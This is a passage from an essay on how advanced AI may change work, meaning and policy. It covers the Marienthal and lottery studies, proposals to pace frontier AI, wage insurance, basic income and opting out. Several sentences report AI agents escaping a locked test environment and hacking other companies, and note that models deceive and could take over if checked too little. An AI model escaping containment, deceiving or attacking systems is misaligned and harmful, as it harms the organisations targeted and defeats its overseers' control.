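The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman's list sets a low bar, because people in 1000 BCE did everything on it. Foragers did too, so the list is compatible with a change as large as the one Cotra describes.

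Altman also expects people to find new jobs. He imagines a subsistence farmer of a thousand years ago looking at modern office work and concluding that we have "fake jobs" and are playing games to amuse ourselves. We might think the same of our descendants' jobs, though they would feel important to the people doing them. He thinks people will have one lasting advantage over AI because people care about other people and not much about machines.

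This advantage could support a lot of work. Labour now receives about 60 per cent of the economy's income. If the economy grew tenfold, workers would earn the same total if people spent only 6 per cent of it on human singers, waiters and coaches. But customers would need money to spend, and if a few people owned nearly everything, the rest might compete to entertain them. Many people might also prefer the machine, just as few travellers now miss having a person operate the lift.

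The comparison with the medieval farmer is weaker under deep redundancy, when human effort is no longer needed. An accountant's work might look like a game to the farmer, but a company would be in trouble if all its accountants stopped. If AI could replace them overnight, their work would be more like playing chess, and society would have to decide how much to respect people for doing it.

### Cowen's surplus of meaning

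In his July 2026 talk, Cowen said that people would be "drenched in meaning", to the point of exhaustion, because they would have to rebuild every institution. He called this the most ambitious task humanity has ever undertaken and said people could botch it. He finds almost every pre-1940 building in Buffalo, New York, gorgeous, and those from after the Second World War ugly.

He does not expect mass unemployment. People would collect data for AI systems, take part in medical experiments, and travel abroad to help other countries adopt AI in ways those countries found acceptable. They would argue about who should have authority, and he thinks they would insist on doing so themselves even if AI could argue better. He works harder than before because of AI, and says an 18-year-old would have even more reason to work hard, for fear of falling behind. More leisure would come eventually, perhaps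 in a long retirement after years of intense work.

Urgent work does not give everyone a sense of purpose. Cowen was speaking to researchers at Google DeepMind, who are helping to build AI. He also predicted that about two-thirds of London's conventional professionals, such as lawyers and consultants, would lose their privileged position within 20 to 25 years. Their lives might be dramatic without feeling meaningful. Handloom weavers in the 1820s also lived through a major economic transformation, and for them it mostly meant falling pay.

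Cowen's forecast can be right about the coming decades even if Bostrom is right about what follows. Cowen describes people rebuilding institutions because AI cannot or may not do it for them, while Bostrom describes a time when nobody needs their help. That time might be far enough away that an adult alive today spends a whole career under the conditions Cowen describes and doesn't live to see it.

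### Keynes and the 15-hour week

In *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes predicted that growth would largely end scarcity within a century and that people might work 15 hours a week. He suggested these hours mainly to satisfy people's habit of working, and feared that many would find it hard to live without it.

Cowen says that even Germans, who have a short working week, work 30 to 32 hours. But people have also gained leisure through longer retirements. Someone who works 32 hours a week from age 22 to 65 and lives to 83 averages about 21 hours a week over their adult life, which is closer to the 15-hour week Keynes predicted.

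His forecast is a poor test of life without necessary work, because work never stopped being necessary. Most people still need wages, and employers still need most of those people. People used much of their new wealth to buy more things when they could have worked less, but this suggests only that they do not rush to give up work while it still pays.

### The unemployed of Marienthal

The textile factory in Marienthal, an Austrian village near Vienna, closed in stages between July 1929 and February 1930, and before long about three-quarters of the villagers depended on government support. In the winter of 1931–32, researchers collected diaries, household records and life histories from the village's 478 households. Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel reported the results in *Marienthal*.

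The villagers had far more time but did less with it. Jahoda and colleagues called this leisure a "tragic gift". Loans from the workers' library fell by 49 per cent between 1929 and 1931, even though borrowing had become free. An essay competition for young people on how they saw their future failed because so few entered.

Most of the villagers were also poor, and the researchers found that resilience was linked to income. The women coped differently because they still had homes to run. Organised activity was also popular. About fifty women attended a twice-weekly course in pattern design, which the researchers extended because of high demand.

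Otto Bauer, who led Austria's Social Democrats, had suggested Marienthal as a place to learn whether long unemployment made workers rebellious or apathetic. Clavey (2019), in *Resiliency or Resignation*, argues that the study's later admirers have largely overlooked these political origins. The origins are a reason for caution about the broad conclusion of apathy, but not about the library's records.

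Ninety years later, researchers ran almost the reverse experiment in the same place. From October 2020, the public employment service offered a job to everyone in the municipality who had been out of work for a year or soon would be. Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, paired similar participants and randomly chose one of each pair to start four months earlier. The experiment began with 62 participants, and most went to work for a social enterprise on projects for the town.

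Those who started earlier had more structure in their days, more social contact and a stronger sense of purpose, and felt more valued by others. Their incomes also rose, but their physical health hardly changed. Later surveys found that most of the benefits lasted.

The employment service created the jobs to suit the participants, so work does not have to arise from the market to do people good. This gives some support to Bostrom's idea of artificial purpose. But the participants earned a wage and did work the town could use, so the results do not show whether an invented task with no practical value would help as much.

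### Lottery winners in Sweden

Lotteries give people money without taking away their jobs. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (2017), David Cesarini and colleagues compared Swedish winners with players who had the same chance of winning. Winners cut their yearly earnings by only about 1.1 per cent of the prize. Someone who won a million kronor, two or three years' pay for many Swedes, earned about 11,000 kronor less a year.

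In a later study, *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), Erik Lindqvist and colleagues surveyed players between 5 and 22 years after the draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than similar players who had won little or nothing, and the difference did not fade. The effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were smaller.

Money therefore seems to do lasting good, which suggests that poverty caused part of the misery in Marienthal. But most lottery winners kept working, so the studies measure the effect of being richer far better than the effect of not working.

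### A whole society without necessary work

In all these cases, the wider society still depended on people's work. Most people in Marienthal lost their livelihoods together, but an unemployed weaver there could still feel ashamed because men elsewhere were supporting their families. If nobody anywhere worked, that shame might disappear. But a lottery winner who quits can still volunteer at an understaffed hospital, and in a fully automated society no hospital would need the help. A change that affected everyone could therefore be easier or harder to live with than these cases suggest.

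Newman suggests looking at retired people and the heirs of great fortunes. Retired people have income and free time, but many can look back on a career, and their grandchildren may need looking after. Hereditary aristocrats often grew up without needing to earn a living, but they governed, commanded armies and owned land that other people farmed. Their status depended on ranking above people who had to work. If nobody had to work, everyone would have an aristocrat's leisure, but most people would have no estate to run and nobody to command.

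## Proposals for adapting to rapid change

How well people lived through such a change would depend partly on whether their laws and institutions could keep up. Suppose a legislature takes five years to pass a law. If technology changes ten times faster than now, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, the law arrives after 50 years' worth of change:

change before the response = length of the delay × speed-up

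It would be as if a law that legislators began drafting in 1975 took effect in 2025. To keep up with change as well as they do now, they would have to finish in six months.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses drug approval as an example of slow institutions holding back benefits. He writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the American or European approval process. If change came ten times faster, that period would contain 70 to 80 years' worth of change at today's pace. Volume could add to the delay, because if an agency can assess 100 drugs a year and AI produces 1,000, the backlog grows by nine years' work every year. Amodei wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept computer simulations in place of some tests.

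Political delays can be short when the harm is obvious and legislators roughly know what to do. In March 2020, the US Congress passed an enormous relief package two weeks after the president declared an emergency over Covid-19. Delays are much longer when harm builds up gradually. Britain, for example, took 62 years to pass and enforce a law protecting small children in its textile mills.

The speed-up is uncertain too. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, most of daily life will change slowly enough for ordinary politics to handle. Proposals are therefore more attractive if they would also help in a slow transition. Ideally, they would accommodate people who do not want the new way of life.

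### Slowing AI down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the signatories wanted governments to have the means to slow development if necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

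The signatories explained that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. Two companies might both prefer a world in which both slowed down. But each does better by racing whatever its rival does, because racing takes customers from a rival that slows and avoids losing them to a rival that races. So both race. A way to check what rivals are doing and penalise those who cheat could change that incentive.

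That month OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Altman said afterwards that developers might have to pace AI to give society "enough time" to "harden" against its new abilities. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI also said it hoped to contribute to the work the signatories wanted.

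In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that a slowdown giving researchers an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger from AI. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study how this happens and how to prevent it. He argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little from the weak models of the time.

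*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with an outline for legislation, which the analyst Michael Parekh summarises in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). Companies at or near the frontier would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new model or using it internally. Government or licensed testers could block both training and release, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. Companies could not train or deploy models above set levels of ability without matching improvements in safety.

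The newest element is a waiting period before a much more capable model may help build its successors. Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait.

| Wait | Ordinary change it covers at tenfold speed | Most generations of AI per year | Total wait over six generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.4 years | 26 | 84 days |
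| 60 days | 1.6 years | 6 | 360 days |
| 90 days | 2.5 years | 4 | 540 days |

The third column assumes that each generation needs the help of the one before. A required wait between generations then limits how fast AI can improve, because even an AI that could design its successor in an afternoon would have to stop before the next one. The rapid change this rule guards against may not come if AI turns out to be little help in building better AI, but in that case the rule would be only a small burden on companies.

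The last column uses an assumption from *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, supposes that once AI can improve itself, six more generations would take it beyond human control. He calculates that Anthropic's 14-day wait would then give humanity less than three extra months. Waits of 60 to 90 days would give 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei wants. These are upper limits, because staff and older models can keep working during the wait. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop, whatever its rivals do.

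Amodei considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, links the gap between 14 and 60 days to investors' pressure for new models. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

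Competition with China could defeat the plan even if Congress passed it. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If only the Americans waited, and each wait shortened their lead by the full 60 to 90 days, the lead would be gone after two to six generations. Amodei wants to coordinate with China while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips, which makes agreement harder. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the September plan a "Cold War tactic".

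*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI co-founders Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and to prove their safeguards before passing each threshold. This would limit how capable AI becomes as well as how fast it advances, but only if companies could agree on a measure of intelligence that none of them could game.

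In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest starting the explosion sooner so that the fastest period of change is less extreme. If researchers found many of the possible software improvements now, AI would have fewer left to find in a sudden burst later. This depends on software improvements running out before the burst gets far; otherwise, starting sooner would only bring the danger closer.

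### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones cannot. Testing that cost $20 million a year would take 0.04 per cent of revenue at a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 20 per cent at one with $100 million. Sacks argued that such fixed costs would not work for the many small models that businesses customise for their own use.

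The plan avoids most of this problem by covering only companies at or near the frontier, though the costs could still deter a start-up that hoped to join them. But exempting other companies creates a different weakness because, as VandeHei and Allen note, safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticized the September plan from the opposite side, arguing that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and that the industry should not write its own rules. Amodei had compared evaluators inside AI companies to supervisors inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors have power only because the government requires them. He added that evaluators paid well by Anthropic's backers would not be independent, and that evaluators paid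 badly by someone else would soon apply for jobs at Anthropic.

The November plan partly addresses Karpf's concerns, since it would make evaluators compulsory and let the government block training. The waiting period would also hurt Anthropic more than most companies, because the company with the best model loses the most when it cannot use it. A rule can be good even if its proposer is self-interested. But the law itself needs to settle Karpf's question of who pays the evaluators, and Congress had passed nothing eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

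Slowing AI down would give people more time to argue about the new way of life, and older people might spend more of their lives under familiar conditions, but a slowdown would not let anyone opt out.

### Preparing society for harmful uses

Controlling AI gets harder as more people learn to build it. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues therefore ask how society could reduce the harm from abilities that are already widespread. They distinguish three kinds of measure. Take a criminal who might use AI to attack a hospital's computers:

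- To avoid harm, police and AI companies make the attack less likely, for example by tracing offenders and closing their accounts.
- To defend against harm, the hospital repairs its software so that an attack fails.
- To remedy harm, staff keep backups and paper procedures so that patients still get treatment after an attack succeeds.

Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can keep identifying new risks, choosing responses and carrying them out. It has to do all three faster as AI improves. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that a new ability usually appears first in a few expensive models and spreads as costs fall, which gives society time to prepare. She calls this period an "adaptation buffer".

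MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $1 million about four years later. If AI made this progress ten times faster, the same drop would take about five months, leaving less time to prepare. A software company can repair a flaw in that time, but a country would struggle to replace the control systems of its water supply.

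Cotra proposes using AI's own speed to close this gap. As AI takes over research, companies and governments could direct much of its labour towards protection, such as defence against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, instead of towards making AI more capable. Suppose a company moves from devoting 5 per cent of its AI research to protection to devoting 50 per cent. In the growth equation that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, research speeds up by the 0.75th power of effort. Protective research would then go

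10^0.75 ≈ 5.6 times

as fast, while research on AI's abilities would slow by only about 38 per cent. Part of this is already happening. During Anthropic's 14-day wait, a new model may work on safety and security but not on more capable successors. Parekh also reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, with its models doing much of the searching.

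It is difficult to know how far to trust AI with safety work. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Cotra said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to rely increasingly on AI for theirs. Checking everything the AI produces slows the work down, but checking less may give AI the power to take over. Protective research also helps only when someone puts it into practice, so progress would still depend largely on how quickly organizations such as hospitals and water companies act.

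AI could strengthen people's judgement as well as their computers. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted a couple of months. The result is encouraging, but an AI that can argue people out of false beliefs could probably also argue them into some.

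Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center surveyed 386 technology experts for *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the Age of AI* (2026). Within ten years, 82 per cent expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and society, and 56 per cent thought it would then influence, guide or control most or nearly all human activities and decisions. While 45 per cent thought people would be only a little resilient or not at all, about half were more hopeful.

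The experts surveyed favored an "institutions-first" approach over relying on individual grit. Histories of contact support this view, since the Ache foragers who survived their first epidemics did so because others brought medicine and food, not because they were tougher. But "institutions-first" is clearer about who should act than about what they should do, and a survey of experts who chose to answer cannot test whether any measure works.

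Most protective measures would be worthwhile even in a slow transition, because they address existing problems such as cyberattacks on hospitals. Some would also help people who want little to do with AI. For example, a hospital that keeps paper procedures for emergencies can still treat someone who has no digital identity. But if the main defence against AI-written fraud is a personal AI assistant, anyone who refuses to use one will be an easy target.

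### Wage insurance and cash payments

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI specialists called for action on AI's social and economic effects. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, reported that Daron Acemoglu, an economist known for doubting that AI will raise productivity much, thought AI would probably displace 10 per cent of jobs within a decade. In the United States that is about 16 million jobs.

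The speed of those losses would matter as much as their number. American employers already lay off or dismiss about 20 million people a year, most of whom find other work. Another 16 million losses would raise the yearly total by 8 per cent if they were spread over ten years, but by 80 per cent if they all came in a single year, when fewer employers would be hiring.

Amodei's proposals depend on how long job losses last. If people can still find work, he favours training grants, tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs, and wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when people have to take a lower-paid job.

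The United States has tried wage insurance for workers over 50 who lost jobs to foreign competition. The government paid them half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, up to a total of $10,000. A worker who went from $45,000 a year to $35,000 would receive $5,000 a year. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Benjamin Hyman and colleagues compared people just above and just below the age cutoff. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more over the following years, and the scheme paid for itself through extra tax revenue and lower spending on benefits.

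Wage insurance is therefore a good policy for a slow transition, but it works by getting people into another job, so it wouldn't help anyone whom no employer would hire at a wage they could live on. Amodei suggests long-term income support for these people, possibly through a universal basic income, which is a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Governments could fund it by taxing AI companies or raising taxes on investment gains.

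Alaska comes closest to having a permanent universal basic income. Since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident an equal yearly dividend, often between $1,000 and $2,000, from a public fund built on oil revenue. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not change the share of Alaskans who were employed, although the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. In a test of larger payments, Eva Vivalt and colleagues gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years. The recipients worked one to two hours less per week than people who received $50 a month.

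Fears that cash makes people stop working therefore seem exaggerated at these amounts. But almost everyone in both cases still needed a wage, so the cases, like the Swedish lottery studies, provide little evidence about a society that lives on such payments.

A basic income large enough to live on would be expensive today. Giving each of 340 million Americans $12,000 a year would cost about $4.1 trillion, roughly an eighth of the country's output. If AI doubled the size of the economy, the same payments would take about a sixteenth. But a government that committed to them too early could face huge costs without the growth to cover them.

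Governments can also cut payments for political reasons. In 2016 Alaska's governor cut the state's dividend roughly in half during a budget crisis, even though it was popular and the recipients could vote. People who lived entirely on such a payment would have more to lose. The problem is worse between countries, since a government in Kenya or Bolivia could not easily tax AI companies in California.

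### Owning a share

Public ownership is one way to make payments rise automatically with AI's profits. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Altman proposed that large American companies hand over 2.5 per cent of their value every year in shares, which a national fund would distribute to all adults along with money from a land tax. If nobody sold their shares, the public would hold

1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 22 per cent

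of these companies after ten years. If AI earned little, the shares would be worth little and the state would have promised nothing it couldn't pay. The scheme therefore suits an uncertain transition better than a fixed payment. But poor people might sell their shares early, and the companies would have strong reasons to lobby against the tax or move abroad.

Amodei mentions universal capital accounts, which give everyone investments of their own. The United States has begun a small version, in which the government deposits $1,000 for each child born a citizen from 2025 to 2028. If the money grows by 7 per cent a year, it will be worth about $3,400 when the child turns 18. The accounts would have to be many times larger to replace a wage.

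Kulveit and colleagues warn that income does not guarantee power. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that rivals should agree to share power before anyone knows who will win. They imagine the United States and China promising to respect each other's sovereignty and share the benefits of superintelligence. A rival may well be better off with a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's future wealth than with a 20 per cent chance of all of it.

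Suppose that a country's satisfaction grows with the square root of its share. A guaranteed fifth of the total is then worth √0.2 ≈ 0.45, while a one in five chance of everything is worth only 0.2. The country should accept the guaranteed fifth unless it thinks its chance of winning is above 45 per cent. A deal becomes much harder to reach if both countries are confident of winning, or if their leaders want dominance for its own sake. The winner would also have little reason to keep its promise unless the agreement gave the loser some means of enforcing it.

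### Which problems can wait?

Some preparation would be a waste of time, because later AI could do it much better. If AI research effort grows fivefold a year, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, four-fifths of all the effort up to any given date comes in the year before it. A scientist who spends ten years on a problem that AI will later solve in a week might do better to work on something else.

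MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend early work on three kinds of problem: those that arrive before AI can help with them, those that people can solve only while some opportunity lasts, and those where early work would make AI's help come sooner or reach more people.

| Task | Can it wait for better AI? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for new drugs by hand | Mostly | AI could soon repeat the work much faster |
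| Rules for nanotechnology, or machines built at the scale of atoms | Mostly | The technology will probably come late |
| Stopping a small group from seizing power with AI | No | The group might need only moderately capable AI, and would then control its successors |
| Agreeing who may use resources in space | No | Countries may set new rules by about 2027, and the last major treaty has lasted nearly 60 years |
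| Teaching officials to use AI advice | No | People will not learn faster just because AI improves |

Their test assumes that the later AI will be trustworthy. If it is not, people cannot safely leave anything to it, so research on making AI reliable has to come first.

Several of the proposals would shorten the delays in the speed-mismatch formula. Governments could let civil servants in sensitive jobs use the best AI models and hire technical experts without months of procedure. They could also agree beforehand on a sign that rapid change had begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Without such a sign, each new advance might seem too small to justify action.

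Legislators could pass measures in advance that take effect when such a sign appears. American law already does this with unemployment benefits, which are automatically extended by extra weeks in a state where the unemployment rate rises far enough. A law that provided wage insurance or cash payments once job losses reached a certain level would not need another five years of debate when the losses came, and it would cost almost nothing if they never did.

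Acting early is also risky, because detailed rules for machines that nobody has built are likely to address the wrong problems. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people can seldom foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to control them easily. He says this is why Anthropic at first supported only laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of planning for computers at the start of the industrial revolution illustrates the same problem. Early laws are safest when they increase a government's ability to respond, or expire unless legislators renew them.

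### Could people decline?

Few of these proposals deal directly with people who would prefer to live as they do now. The Amish, a Christian group of about 400,000 people in North America, show that a group can refuse some technologies while living within a modern economy. Each community decides which technologies to accept, and many allow a shared telephone outside the house but no connection to the electricity grid. Their population has doubled about every 20 years.

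The Amish depend on exemptions that outsiders granted them. Congress excused many of them from Social Security taxes in 1965, and in 1972 the Supreme Court let them take their children out of school after the eighth grade. They also need land, and customers for what they make. A fully automated economy could sell competing goods for less and drive up the price of farmland. A cash income would then help only if it rose as fast as the price of land.

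A simpler way to protect individuals might be to give them a right to see a human doctor or deal with a human official. Governments could build on European Union law, which already lets people refuse, with some exceptions, important decisions that a computer makes alone. The new right would help whether AI spreads quickly or slowly, though access to a human doctor would depend on people still training as doctors.

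No law could let people opt out of every effect of AI. An Amish farmer who never touched a computer would still live under a government that relied on AI, and could catch a disease designed with AI.
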